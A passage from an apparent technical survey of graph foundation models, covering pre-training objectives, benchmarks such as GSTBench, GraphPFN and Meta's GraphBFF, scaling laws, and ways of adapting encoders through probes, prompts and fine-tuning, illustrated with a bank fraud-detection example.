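Here $q_i$ and $q_i'$ are the embeddings of node $i$ in the two copies, and sim measures how similar two vectors are. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

Suppose P's embedding has a similarity of 0.9 to P in the other copy, 0.8 to Q and 0.1 to R. With a temperature of 0.5, the fraction for P is 0.50 and its loss is 0.70. Training can reduce the loss by pushing P away from Q. If their similarity falls to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.37.

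That is correct if P and Q are different kinds of account but a mistake if both belong to the same fraud ring, and the loss has no labels to distinguish the two cases. Bahi calls the choice of these negative examples delicate, because two parts of a graph can be more alike than they look. The alterations carry a similar risk. Deleting a random citation rarely changes a paper's subject, but deleting one payment may remove the only evidence that an account is laundering money, in which case the loss trains the encoder to ignore that evidence.

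Contrastive methods can work well when pre-training and testing use the same graph. In *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?*, Copetti, De Grandis and Santambrogio (2026) tuned eight objectives on each of six graphs. A version of GraphCL had the best validation score on Cora and Pubmed, and it beat a plain classifier trained on neighbour-averaged features by about 1.7 percentage points on both.

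### Rebuild hidden features

GraphMAE hides the features of some nodes, computes embeddings from everything else, and trains a decoder to restore what is missing. Its loss compares the direction of the original feature vector $x_i$ with that of the restored vector $z_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\big(1-\cos(x_i,z_i)\big)^{\gamma}$$

$M$ is the set of hidden nodes. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The exponent $\gamma$ makes training concentrate on hard cases. With $\gamma=2$, a restored vector with a cosine of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and one with a cosine of 0.5 adds 0.25.

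The encoder has to use the surrounding papers to restore a paper's features, so this objective teaches it how a node's features relate to its neighbours', which is close to what most node tasks need. The objective is only useful if the features are informative, though, and training the encoder to restore a column of random account numbers would waste compute.

Too much training can also lower accuracy. In one of Copetti and colleagues' set-ups on Cora, GraphMAE did best after 50 to 75 updates and had dropped by more than ten points by update 300.

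### Five objectives on one citation graph

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GSTBench*, tested whether such objectives teach anything that transfers to other graphs. They pre-trained encoders on ogbn-papers100M, a public citation graph with about 100 million papers and 1.6 billion links, then applied them to eight smaller graphs. The features for all the graphs came from the same sentence encoder, so the inputs were compatible. They tested five objectives: GraphMAE, DGI, plain link prediction, GRACE and VGAE. GRACE is a contrastive method that drops links and features, while VGAE rebuilds the graph's links and keeps the embeddings close to a normal distribution.

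The table gives averages for a standard GNN. For node tasks, the encoder was frozen and a small classifier was trained on five labelled nodes per class. For link tasks, all the weights were trained further, and a score of 1 means the true link always ranked first.

| Pre-training | Node accuracy, citation and Wikipedia graphs | Node accuracy, shopping graphs | Link score, citation and Wikipedia graphs |
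|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 68.3% | 32.6% | 0.720 |
| GraphMAE | 71.4% | 36.3% | 0.749 |
| VGAE | 68.4% | 36.8% | 0.691 |
| GRACE | 68.4% | 32.6% | 0.719 |
| DGI | 67.3% | 32.1% | 0.719 |
| Link prediction | 68.7% | 33.7% | 0.739 |

GraphMAE and link prediction both beat random weights in all three columns, but GraphMAE improved node tasks much more. GraphMAE did not improve accuracy on Amazon Ratings, one of the shopping graphs, where VGAE raised it from 26% to 35%. GRACE, DGI and link prediction changed node accuracy by at most about one percentage point, which is within the variation between different choices of labelled nodes.

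The link scores are harder to explain, because rebuilding features helped link prediction more than pre-training on link prediction did, and VGAE, which also trains on links, made it worse. These results go against Bahi's main practical lesson from earlier work, which is to match the pre-training task to the later one. An objective's name is therefore an unreliable guide to the tasks it will help. The gains came mostly from two small citation graphs, and on the shopping graphs every method scored about the same.

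Song and colleagues think GraphMAE does well because restoring features preserves the meaning the sentence encoder put into them. If they are right, the result may not hold for the bank's 12 statistics. They also chose each method's checkpoint by its node accuracy on the target graphs. A user with few labels could not do this, and it gives every pre-trained row a small advantage over the random one.

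### Match a subgraph to its description

GraphCLIP, the model that learns from written summaries of subgraphs, uses the contrastive loss above but compares each subgraph's embedding with the embedding of its summary instead of with a second copy of the graph. The other summaries serve as negatives. According to *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025), training updates only the graph encoder, so the graph embeddings are aligned to fixed text embeddings.

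This teaches the encoder to place a node near a description of its surroundings. That is useful for zero-shot classification and for retrieval, such as finding the nodes that best fit a written query.

Graph-text training depends on the quality of its pairs of graph and text. A language model may write a vague or wrong summary of a subgraph, and the standard loss then aligns the subgraph with it as strongly as with a good one. *Learning Noise-Resilient and Transferable Graph-Text Alignment via Dynamic Quality Assessment* (2025) replaces the loss in GraphCLIP with one that adjusts to pair quality. With clean text, the two losses performed about equally when given a few labelled examples, but with noisy text the new loss was clearly better. Text is also often missing, since many products have no description and many users have no profile. *S2Aligner* (2026) adapts graph-text training to such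 graphs and reports better zero-shot node classification than earlier alignment methods on most of its tests.

### Practise on synthetic graphs

A prior-data fitted network can train on synthetic datasets, without a real graph, if those datasets contain links as well as features and labels.

*GraphPFN* builds each dataset by generating a graph, then its features and labels. To make the graph, it generates several random graphs with communities and overlays another such graph so that the communities overlap, as they do in real networks. It also adds many nodes with few links, mostly to nodes that already have many. To make the features and labels, it runs random numbers through a neural network with random weights. Some units of this network use only a node's own values, while others also combine the values of its neighbours. The proportion of each kind varies between datasets. *GraphPFN*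 then picks some units at random as the features and another as the label.

The loss for classification is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\log p_\theta\big(y_q\mid G,X,Y_C\big)+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{link}}$$

where $Q$ is the set of nodes to predict, $y_q$ is the true label of node $q$, and $Y_C$ contains the labels that the model receives. For numerical labels, squared error replaces the logarithm. The last term is the masked-link loss at a tenth of its weight. Leaving it out made results worse or about the same on GraphPFN's eight industrial test datasets.

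Neighbours matter in only some of the synthetic datasets, so a fixed rule such as "copy the neighbours' label" does badly. The model has to infer from the labelled nodes how much to rely on the links, and an ordinary GNN can't do this when it is moved from a citation network to a fraud network. In theory, enough training brings the model's predictions close to the best possible for data from the same generator.

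The generator matters because of that last condition. Replacing GraphPFN's training graphs with ones whose links were purely random worsened results on all eight datasets. A plain community model did about as well as the original, more elaborate one. The quantity of graphs seems to matter less after a point. In *Learning Posterior Predictive Distributions for Node Classification from Synthetic Graph Priors*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model, NodePFN, whose accuracy peaked at about 250,000 graphs. On Texas, a small graph where linked nodes differ, accuracy had risen from 53% to 76% by that point. GraphPFN used 1.6 million graphs, but on the datasets where links matter most, it made most of its progress within the first 160,000 to 320,000.

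GraphPFN also tests whether this pre-training made the difference. It compares the pre-trained model with a version whose graph layers start from random weights, after fine-tuning both on each real dataset. The version with random weights did worse on all eight datasets.

Real graphs can still fall outside anything the generator produces. In a road network from the test set, two places are on average 130 links apart, while the largest average in a sample of 10,000 synthetic graphs was under 10. GraphPFN nevertheless beat well-tuned GNNs on that network, so such a mismatch doesn't necessarily make the model perform poorly. The model also has firmer limits, since it predicts only properties of nodes, handles at most ten classes without a workaround, and needs the whole graph in memory at once.

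### Fitting a large graph into memory

Memory is a problem for every objective that uses real graphs. To compute a node's embedding with three rounds of message passing, the program needs everything within three links of that node. If each node is an account with 100 partners, a single embedding can require data from a million accounts.

One solution is to split the graph into pieces. Song and colleagues could not fit the citation graph ogbn-papers100M on even a high-end graphics card, so they used METIS, a standard partitioning program, to split it into 11,105 pieces of about 10,000 papers each. The pieces average 61,357 citations, or about 680 million in total. The full graph has 1.6 billion, so more than half of the citations seem to have linked papers in different pieces and been left out of training.

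The alternative is to collect a small subgraph around each node, as GraphCLIP does, which requires choosing how far from the node to go. Liu, Ding and Xie (2026) argue in *Learning Graph Foundation Models on Riemannian Graph-of-Graphs* that a fixed distance can't suit every task, because two links are often enough to identify a paper's subject, but detecting fraud may take more than four, since fraudsters hide behind long chains of transactions. Their model, R-GFM, collects a subgraph at every distance from one link up to a maximum. It raises the maximum until the graphics card runs out of memory, so the model's reach depends partly on hardware.

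### GraphBFF's two kinds of attention

The largest published attempt to pre-train on a real graph is GraphBFF, which Bechler-Speicher and colleagues described in February 2026. The graph, from Meta, has about 50 billion nodes and links, with 12 node types and 20 relation types covering financial, social, business and infrastructure data. The model has 1.4 billion weights. Its only training objective is masked link prediction, with one billion links as targets. Training took at most 12 hours on 64 Nvidia B200 chips.

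Bechler-Speicher and colleagues deliberately chose this simple objective because they conjecture that enough data makes up for a simple training task, as it has in other fields. They tried no other objective. Song and colleagues got mixed results for link prediction, but they used a much smaller model on a graph with a single type of link, so neither study shows whether another objective would do better at this scale.

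The encoder is a transformer that replaces the plain average of a GNN with attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the nodes. For node $v$ and neighbour $u$, the weight is

$$\alpha_{uv}=\frac{\exp\big(q_v\cdot k_u/\sqrt{d}+b_{uv}\big)}{\sum_{u'}\exp\big(q_v\cdot k_{u'}/\sqrt{d}+b_{u'v}\big)}$$

Learned matrices produce the vector $q_v$ from node $v$ and the vector $k_u$ from its neighbour $u$. Both vectors have length $d$, and their product is large when the neighbour is relevant. The term $b_{uv}$ adds information about the link, such as the amount of a payment. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1.

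GraphBFF applies this formula in two ways. Type-conditioned attention covers direct neighbours and uses separate matrices and a separate sum for each set of relation types. Type-agnostic attention uses shared matrices and puts all neighbours into one sum. It reaches nodes two links away, but samples at most ten random neighbours at each step because some nodes in Meta's graph have millions. A small network merges the two results.

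Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that neither kind is enough alone, and their proof is easy to restate using bank accounts. In this example, accounts can be linked by a shared device or by a payment from one to the other. Each neighbour has one feature, which is 1 if investigators have flagged that account and 0 if not, and all neighbours in a sum get equal weight.

| Account | Neighbours that share a device | Neighbours with payments | Type-conditioned averages (device, payment) | Type-agnostic average |
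|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one flagged | three unflagged | 1, 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | three flagged | one unflagged | 1, 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | one flagged | one unflagged | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | one unflagged | one flagged | 0, 1 | 0.5 |

Type-conditioned attention gives accounts 1 and 2 the same result because averaging within a type discards the number of neighbours. Type-agnostic attention distinguishes them, but it can't distinguish account 3, which shares a device with a flagged account, from account 4, which only traded with one.

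Removing the type-agnostic part of the model lowered scores by 3 to 6 points on most of Meta's tasks, while removing the type-conditioned part lowered them by 7 to 30 points. The second drop is larger partly because the type-conditioned part contains about 85% of the weights.

### Why the batches need balancing

Training updates the model's weights after each batch of links. If one link in 10,000 records a shared device and the rest are payments, a random batch of 1,024 links will include a shared device about one time in ten. The model would learn payments well but get only a few noisy updates for shared devices, even though shared devices may be the better sign of fraud.

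GraphBFF balances its batches at two points. The first is when data move from storage into memory. A clustering program cuts the graph into small groups of nodes, and each group gets a score for how far its mix of types differs from that of the whole graph:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,p_G)=\sum_{t}p_k(t)\log\frac{p_k(t)}{p_G(t)}$$

Here $p_k(t)$ is the share of type $t$ in group $k$, and $p_G(t)$ is its share in the whole graph. If the graph is 80% customers and 20% merchants, a group with 75% customers and 25% merchants scores 0.007, and one with 20% customers and 80% merchants scores 0.83. The program loads groups in order, lowest score first, until memory is full. This keeps the mix of types in early batches close to that of the whole graph, which matters because biased early batches can send training in a poor direction.

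For each mini-batch sent to a GPU, the program takes target links of one relation type, cycling through the types in order. With 20 types, each gets every twentieth batch. If a rare type runs out of links, the program reuses them.

The method leaves the groups with the highest scores out of pre-training. This could matter for fraud detection, because investigators are sometimes looking for an unusual mix of node types. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues report that the method keeps training stable, but they publish no comparison with ordinary batches, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

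### Ten tasks inside one company

Meta tested the model on ten internal tasks (seven on nodes and three on links) in finance, security, social data and attribution. The graphs for these tasks were not used in pre-training and were not connected to the pre-training data, though they came from the same company and used the same types of node. The researchers froze the encoder and trained only a small network on its embeddings, using 98 to 50,000 labels per task.

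In nine tasks the model predicts a class, and in the remaining one it predicts a number. The classification tasks are scored from 0 to 100 by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most of the true cases with few false alarms. The baselines, all trained from scratch on each task, were a plain neural network that ignores the graph, three published graph transformers (HGT, HAN and GraphGPS), and a small GraphBFF transformer.

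The pre-trained model was best on all ten tasks. On Task 1 it scored 88.1, against 76.9 for the best baseline. The largest gap, 95.2 against 63.7 on Task 9, is the source of the "up to 31" points in the paper's abstract. The runner-up on that task was the plain network, while HGT and HAN, which did use the graph, scored below 40. They may have been weak baselines for that task, so the 31 points shouldn't be read as the gain over a good graph model.

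Some of the advantage remains with very little labelled data. On Task 9, the model scored 87.4 with ten labelled examples per class. On Task 10, the model's own link predictor beat every graph baseline by about ten points without labels. On Task 8, the same approach scored only 55, while the plain network trained on labels scored 86.

The model's score also depends on how much of the surrounding graph it receives, as Liu, Ding and Xie would expect. On Task 5 it scored 61 with neighbours one link away, 84 with two and 96 with three. For zero-shot prediction on Task 9, however, its score fell from 77 with one link to 39 with two. A user would have to find the right distance for each task.

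The comparison is fair for a team at Meta choosing between this encoder and a small model of its own, and the encoder performs better. But it doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to pre-training, because the baselines were about as large as the small network on top of the encoder, and none used either a full-size encoder with random weights or a simple average of neighbours' features. Results from Copetti and colleagues show why those checks are useful. On Cora, their pre-trained GNNs reached 80.1% accuracy on average, up from 73.2% with random weights, but two rounds of plain averaging with no encoder reached 82.0%.

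The tasks are also numbered rather than named, and nobody outside the company has the data. The February version of the abstract by Bechler-Speicher and colleagues called GraphBFF "the first end-to-end recipe" for such models and said it applied to "arbitrary" graphs. A later version drops both claims.

### What more data would buy

Before training a model of this size, it helps to know whether the money should go on more weights or more data. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained models of nine sizes, from one million to four billion weights, on eight amounts of data, from 300,000 to one billion target links. They then fitted a formula that earlier work had used for language models:

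$$L(N,D)=L_\infty+\Big(\frac{N_c}{N}\Big)^{\alpha_N}+\Big(\frac{D_c}{D}\Big)^{\alpha_D}$$

$L$ is the loss on held-out links, $N$ is the number of weights, and $D$ is the number of distinct target links. $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large $N$ and $D$ become. The fit gave $N_c=21{,}000$ and $\alpha_N=0.703$ for model size, and $D_c=4.7$ and $\alpha_D=0.188$ for data size.

For the model that Meta tested, the two terms are

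$$\Big(\frac{2.1\times10^{4}}{1.4\times10^{9}}\Big)^{0.703}\approx0.0004\qquad\Big(\frac{4.7}{10^{9}}\Big)^{0.188}\approx0.027$$

The data term is almost 70 times larger, so data is the bottleneck. The same formula shows what a change of plan would do:

| Weights | Target links | Model term | Data term | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 1 billion | 0.0004 | 0.0272 | 0.0276 |
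| 2.8 billion | 1 billion | 0.0002 | 0.0272 | 0.0274 |
| 1.4 billion | 2 billion | 0.0004 | 0.0239 | 0.0243 |
| 140 million | 1 billion | 0.0021 | 0.0272 | 0.0292 |

Doubling the data lowers the loss about 20 times as much as doubling the model. But the data exponent is small, so the loss falls slowly as the data grows. Halving the data term would take 40 times as many links, or 40 billion, which is close to the total in Meta's graph.

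The last row is the most useful for anyone with a smaller budget, because it shows that a model with a tenth of the weights would lose only 0.0016. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues conclude that model and data must grow together, but by their own constants the 1.4-billion-weight model is already much larger than a billion links justify.

That reading calls for caution. The paper doesn't report the floor, so we don't know how much of the total loss these differences make up. The constants come from one company's graph and may not hold for others. The formula also predicts how well a model guesses hidden links, not how well it performs on a task such as fraud detection. Song and colleagues found with GraphMAE that a lower pre-training loss usually went with better accuracy on later tasks, but that accuracy levelled off and sometimes fell while the loss kept improving. Meta published task results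 only for the 1.4-billion-weight model, so we don't know whether a smaller one would do as well on those tasks.

### Public graphs and private ones

The public graph ogbn-papers100M has enough links to repeat the experiment, with 1.6 billion citations compared with the billion target links that GraphBFF used. But it has only one type of node and one type of link, and it covers a single subject. Elliptic2, the Bitcoin graph, has far fewer links. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues say the public lacks data that is at once large, varied and of high quality, and they suggest this as one reason graph models have lagged behind those for text and images. *GraphBench* (2025), a collection of public datasets from fields such as chip design and weather, may help with variety. It describes plans to extend the collection for training foundation models, but it currently lists large graphs among the problems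 that existing methods handle badly.

Adding variety to the pre-training data may be more useful than adding volume. *GraphFM* (Lachi et al.) pre-trained one model on molecules, citation networks and product graphs, and found that diverse data gave better results than a single source. Mixing synthetic graphs with real ones made the model more stable and easier to adapt.

GraphBFF is not available to outsiders. Neither the paper nor its abstract page links to weights, code or data, although Bechler-Speicher and colleagues describe their work as a reproducible blueprint. Another company with its own graph could follow that blueprint, but a small lender would have to choose among models trained on public or synthetic graphs, such as Acacia or GraphPFN.

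## Adapting a pre-trained model to node, link and graph tasks

A small component called a head turns a pre-trained encoder's embeddings into predictions. Node, link and graph tasks each need their own head, but they can share one encoder.

### One encoder, three heads

The hand-set encoder from the first section gave the three accounts the embeddings P (3, 2), Q (1, 3) and R (0, 4).

A node head takes one embedding at a time. A simple one multiplies each entry by a weight, adds the results to get $s$, and returns $1/(1+e^{-s})$ as the probability of fraud. With weights of 1.5 and −1, P's sum is 2.5 and its probability is 0.92. The probabilities for Q and R are 0.18 and 0.02. To predict a number, such as next month's balance, the head returns $s$ itself.

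A link head takes two embeddings. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results, as in the first section, gives the same score in both directions, so it can't distinguish payer from payee. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues instead join the two embeddings end to end and pass them through a two-layer network. The input for "P pays Q" is then (3, 2, 1, 3), and for "Q pays P" it is (1, 3, 3, 2). A unit with weights (1, −1, −1, 1) that replaces negative sums with zero returns 3 for the first input and 0 for the second.

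A graph head pools all the embeddings into one vector. The first section used their sum, (4, 9), but a head can also use their mean, about (1.3, 3). Adding a second copy of this group would double the sum but leave the mean unchanged. A head that uses the mean therefore gives the same output for a ring of three accounts and a ring of thirty with the same mix of embeddings.

### Turning every question into a subgraph

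Another option is to give all three tasks the same form. According to *Preserving Geometric Integrity in Graph Prompting via Measure-Constrained Optimal Transport* (2026), All-in-One, a different model from One for All, turns node and link tasks into graph tasks. In outline, such a method cuts out a small subgraph around the node or node pair, encodes it, pools the embeddings and classifies the result.

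P's subgraph contains the accounts within one link of P, namely P itself and Q. Within it, both accounts average the same two rows, so both get the embedding (3, 2), and pooling them also gives (3, 2). R's subgraph contains Q and R and gives (0, 4). Q's subgraph is the whole graph and gives (1.3, 3).

Link tasks are harder because pooling discards which nodes the question is about. The subgraph around P and Q contains all three accounts, as does the one around P and R, so pooling gives (1.3, 3) for both pairs, although P and Q have traded and P and R have not. Subgraphs rarely coincide like this in a large graph, but pooling loses this information even when they differ. One for All and GFT keep it by adding a node that connects only to the nodes in question.

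GPPT converts node tasks into link tasks instead. It learns one vector per class and scores how well each node links to each vector. If the vector for fraud were (1, 0) and the one for honest were (0, 1), P would score 3 for fraud and 2 for honest, and Q would score 1 and 3. This suits an encoder pre-trained on link prediction. AnyGraph similarly uses artificial class nodes, so it can't predict numbers, as Platonov and colleagues point out.

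### From zero-shot use to full fine-tuning

The head needs weights, and a user may want to adjust the encoder too. The table lists the options from lightest to heaviest. Platonov and colleagues measured the times for GraphPFN on six datasets, using one high-end graphics card.

| Method | What training changes | Labels from the new graph | Computing | Pre-trained weights left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
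| Zero-shot | Nothing | None | One pass | All |
| In-context learning | Nothing | Some, as part of the input | One heavy pass (6 seconds to 2.5 minutes) | All |
| Probe | A small classifier | From one per class | One pass through the encoder, then light training | All |
| Graph prompt | Vectors added to the input, usually also the head | From one per class | Many passes through the encoder | All |
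| Partial fine-tuning | Some encoder weights or small added matrices, and the head | Usually more than a probe | Many passes, with fewer weights to update | Most |
| Full fine-tuning | Everything | Usually the most | Many passes (4 minutes to 3.5 hours per run) | None |

The labels column is a rough guide for the last two rows. There is no fixed minimum number of labels, but a method that changes more weights can more easily memorise a small set.

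The choice of model may limit how it can be adapted. GCOPE and SAMGPT always need training on the new graph. Platonov and colleagues could use AnyGraph and TAG only in context, but could use GraphPFN and G2T-FM either in context or with training.

### Prediction without training

Zero-shot methods for nodes usually rely on text, as One for All does. The simplest method ignores the links. It embeds each node's description and each class name with a language model, then assigns each node the class with the most similar embedding. *Prompt Tuning without Labeled Samples for Zero-Shot Node Classification in Text-Attributed Graphs* (2026) uses BERT and RoBERTa this way as baselines.

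The links can then adjust these first guesses. *When Links Mislead* (2026) gives the standard step:

$$q_v=\pi_v+w\sum_{u\in N(v)}\pi_u$$

Here $\pi_v$ holds node $v$'s class scores, and $w$ sets how much its neighbours count. Suppose Q has neighbours P and R, and the scores for fraud and honest are (0.45, 0.55) for Q, (0.9, 0.1) for P and (0.3, 0.7) for R. With $w=0.5$, Q's totals are 1.05 for fraud and 0.95 for honest, so its predicted class changes from honest to fraudulent. This improves the prediction if fraudsters trade with each other, but it is a mistake if P chose an honest partner as camouflage. A bank with no labels can't easily check which is true.

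*CHARM* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen large language model as the head for node and link tasks on graphs of Amazon products with text and images. A trained graph module converts a product and its surroundings into vectors, which the language model receives together with a question. The language model scores the category names for node tasks, and "yes" and "no" for link tasks. The researchers trained the graph module on both tasks in two product domains, then applied it unchanged to a third.

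Across five target graphs, node accuracy ranged from 17% to 59% and link accuracy from 58% to 84%. Link accuracy is higher partly because guessing already gets half of the links right. On the Arts graph, node accuracy was 23% among 13 categories, about three times the rate of guessing, while link accuracy was 59%, only nine points above guessing.

In-context learning uses labels as input. A bank that confirms ten new frauds adds ten labelled rows to the context and runs the model again. The drawback is that each prediction run has to process the labelled accounts along with the new ones, whereas a classifier no longer needs the labelled accounts once it is trained.

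### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier on top of a frozen encoder. The node head's weights of 1.5 and −1 are what one step of such training produces. Suppose investigators know that P is fraudulent and R is honest. With both weights at zero, each account starts with a probability of 0.5, which is 0.5 too low for P and 0.5 too high for R. A gradient step of size 1 adds half of P's embedding to the weights and subtracts half of R's:

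$$0.5\,(3,2)-0.5\,(0,4)=(1.5,-1)$$

Actual training repeats this many times over more accounts. It still takes little compute because the encoder computes each embedding only once. The bank can then store the embeddings and try as many probes as it likes. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tried 52 settings for each of Meta's tasks.

*What Makes Graph Unified* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) skips even this training. It averages the embeddings of the labelled nodes in each class to get a prototype, then assigns every other node to the class with the most similar prototype. With P and R as the only labelled examples, Q's cosine similarity is 0.79 to the fraudulent prototype and 0.95 to the honest one, so the method classifies Q as honest.

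With so few labels, scores depend heavily on which examples the user happens to have. On some of Meta's tasks, they did not rise steadily as the number of examples per class went from one to ten.

### A graph prompt, step by step

A graph prompt changes the input so that a frozen encoder gives better results on a new task. *When Prompting Meets Spiking* (2026) states the general problem as

$$\min_{\theta,\mathcal{P}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\Phi(\tilde{\mathcal{G}}(X,A;\mathcal{P})),\,\theta\big)$$

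where $f_\Phi$ is the frozen encoder, $\mathcal{P}$ is the prompt, $\tilde{\mathcal{G}}$ is the graph with the prompt added, and $\theta$ is the head. Training adjusts $\mathcal{P}$ and $\theta$ and leaves $\Phi$ alone.

GPF, a 2023 method, uses the simplest prompt, a single learned vector added to every node's features. Suppose a second bank has the same three accounts but also counts standing orders, so every account shows four more payments a day. The encoder and head from the first bank give Q, an honest account, a 0.99 probability of fraud.

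1. The prompt starts at (0, 0), so it changes nothing at first. The second bank labels P as fraudulent and Q as honest.
2. The program runs both accounts through the encoder and head. P's prediction is already right, and Q's is 0.99 too high.
3. The program works backwards through the fixed weights to find how the prompt affects Q's sum. Raising its first entry by 1 raises the sum by 1.5, and raising its second entry by 1 lowers the sum by 2.5.
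4. A gradient step of size 0.8 moves the prompt to about (−1.2, 2). The encoder keeps every weight, and to isolate the prompt's effect, this example keeps the head fixed too.

| Account | Features | Probability of fraud | Features with prompt | Embedding with prompt | Probability with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (12, 1) | over 0.99 | (10.8, 3) | (3.8, 4) | 0.85 |
| Q | (6, 3) | 0.99 | (4.8, 5) | (1.8, 5) | 0.09 |
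| R | (6, 5) | 0.27 | (4.8, 7) | (0, 6) | under 0.01 |

The learned prompt makes every account two years older, whereas the obvious correction, (−4, 0), would have removed the four extra payments. The prompt gets the labelled accounts right but doesn't describe how the two banks differ, so someone inspecting it would learn little.

This prompt contains two numbers, and for a bank with 12 features it would contain 12. Its small size saves storage more than computation, because each training step still needs a forward and backward pass through the encoder on the graph, whereas a probe can reuse stored embeddings.

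It is less clear how much one shared vector can do. *Learning and Editing Universal Graph Prompt Tuning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits GPF with a proof that such a vector is equivalent to any manipulation of the graph, whatever the pre-training. That can't be true for every node separately. In the example, no shared vector can make Q look more suspicious than P while the head stays fixed, because the vector shifts both accounts identically.

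Other prompts are more flexible. GPF-plus learns several basis vectors and gives each node its own mixture of them. EdgePrompt adds learned vectors to the links, and All-in-One attaches a small graph of learned nodes, which changes the connections as well as the features. *Graph Prompting for Graph Learning Models* (2025) describes RELIEF, which uses reinforcement learning to decide which nodes need a prompt. *Learning and Editing Universal Graph Prompt Tuning via Reinforcement Learning* argues that leaving out any node strictly reduces what the prompts can express. But a bank with ten labels may prefer a less expressive prompt, which is less able to memorise them.

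### Changing the encoder itself

Partial fine-tuning changes a chosen part of the encoder. One common method, LoRA, keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses $W+BA$. If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000, full training adjusts a million numbers. If $B$ is 1,000 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 1,000, LoRA adjusts 16,000.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues suggest adapting GraphBFF with LoRA and note that a user could limit it to the matrices for particular types of node or link. A bank could then adapt only the part that handles shared devices. For a type of node missing from pre-training, they propose adding and training new weights, possibly with the rest of the model frozen. Their experiments cover only probes and zero-shot use, so they don't show how well either idea works.

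In full fine-tuning, a new head with random weights can damage a good encoder, because the head's early errors push the encoder's weights in arbitrary directions. *Toward a universal foundation model for graph-structured data* (Mostafa, Xing and Islam, 2026) therefore describes training in two stages. The first stage freezes the encoder and trains only the head and an input layer. The second trains everything together, with the encoder's learning rate set to a hundredth of the head's.

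Platonov and colleagues needed only ten training runs to fine-tune GraphPFN on a dataset, because the learning rate was the only setting left to choose, but those runs took from 40 minutes to 1.3 days. Fine-tuning usually gave better results than using the model in context. It also takes more storage, because each task needs its own copy of the model. Fully fine-tuning GraphBFF for ten tasks would require storing 14 billion weights, while ten probes could share the original 1.4 billion.

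The first four methods in the table leave every pre-trained weight unchanged, including any that carry a backdoor. Later sections cover how much of a backdoor survives fine-tuning.

### What counts as zero-shot

A zero-shot model is attractive to a lender that has no confirmed frauds to use as labels, but papers use "zero-shot" in different ways. *ZeroGAR* (2026), a study of attacks on zero-shot graph models, defines it strictly. The model gets no labelled nodes from the new graph and no further training for the task, and the new graph shares no nodes or classes with the training graphs. The training graphs may have labels.

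Bechler-Speicher and colleagues object that much "zero-shot" work on nodes breaks such rules by using labels from the pre-training graph, a point they credit to the paper behind G2T-FM. For example, a bank could train a model with fraud labels for half its accounts and test it on the other half. This is ordinary supervised learning, and the test would reveal little about how well the model would work at another bank.

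They also argue that zero-shot node classification is not well defined for an encoder like theirs. An embedding might have 256 entries while the task has two classes, and a layer can learn to map one to the other only from labels. Equal sizes wouldn't help much, either. P's embedding (3, 2) has two entries for two classes, but nothing in pre-training made the first entry mean "fraud".

Masked link prediction avoids this problem because pre-training already produces a head that scores pairs of nodes, and that head works the same way on a new graph. This holds only if the new task is also to predict whether a link exists. The pre-trained head cannot classify existing links, for example by labelling a payment as fraudulent.

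The argument about nodes does not hold for models that use text. CHARM gets the meaning of each class from its name, so it can classify nodes in a product domain from which it has seen no labels. The argument does apply to GraphBFF, and its node evaluation is consistent with that. It only plots the embeddings and shows that the classes separate better than they do with raw features. This is encouraging, but colouring the points requires labels, and the plot does not predict any node's class.

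Even a well-defined zero-shot task can depend on labels in practice. GraphBFF's zero-shot link scores vary sharply with how far into the surrounding graph its input extends, and a user needs labels to find the best distance.

Two papers from 2026 apply the term to methods that use labels from the dataset they are tested on. Mostafa and colleagues fit a logistic regression on the training labels of each new graph, which makes their method a probe. He and colleagues say they use no labelled samples from the target datasets for graph classification, but their appendix describes each class's prototype as an average of its labelled training graphs.

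| Method | How it reaches an answer | Labels from the target data | Training on the target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHARM (Yang and colleagues) | Compares category names, or "yes" and "no" | None | None |
| GraphBFF, link tasks (Bechler-Speicher and colleagues) | Uses the pre-trained link head | None | None |
| SliGFM, graph tasks (He and colleagues) | Finds the nearest class prototype | Yes | None |
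| Protein model (Mostafa and colleagues) | Uses a logistic probe | Yes | Input layer and probe |

Only the first two would work for the lender with no confirmed frauds, and the second only for predicting links.

### Averaging nodes to classify graphs

SliGFM (He et al., July 2026) is an attempt to carry node embeddings over to whole graphs. It first puts the feature columns in a comparable order, starting with those that have the smallest average squared difference between linked nodes. Among the three accounts, the average is 18 for payments and 4 for age in years, so age comes first. If the bank recorded age in months, the average for age would be 576 and payments would come first, so the order is meaningful only if the columns share a common scale.

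The model then cuts the ordered columns into overlapping windows, encodes each window with the same small network, and combines the results with a transformer. Windows of 256 columns generally worked best. The bank's 12 statistics would fill 12 of those columns, and zeros would fill the other 244.

For graph classification, He and colleagues average the node embeddings and compare the result with the class prototypes. On two-class tasks, SliGFM reached 64.6% accuracy for film collaborations (IMDB-BINARY) and 73.8% for proteins (DD). On ENZYMES, which has six classes, it reached 24.0%, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

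These results suggest that a plain average keeps some useful information about the whole graph. They aren't strong evidence of progress, because the closest earlier model, TFSGFM, was within a point on all three datasets. SliGFM also beat a supervised GNN, but that GNN scored only 44.7% on DD, below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

It is also unclear whether the same encoder handled both node and graph tasks. The main text describes the result as a transfer of node-level representations, without a separate graph encoder. But according to the appendix, the researchers pre-trained SliGFM "at the graph level" for these tests. If so, the experiment shows that one design can serve both kinds of task, which is less useful to someone who wants to download a single set of weights.

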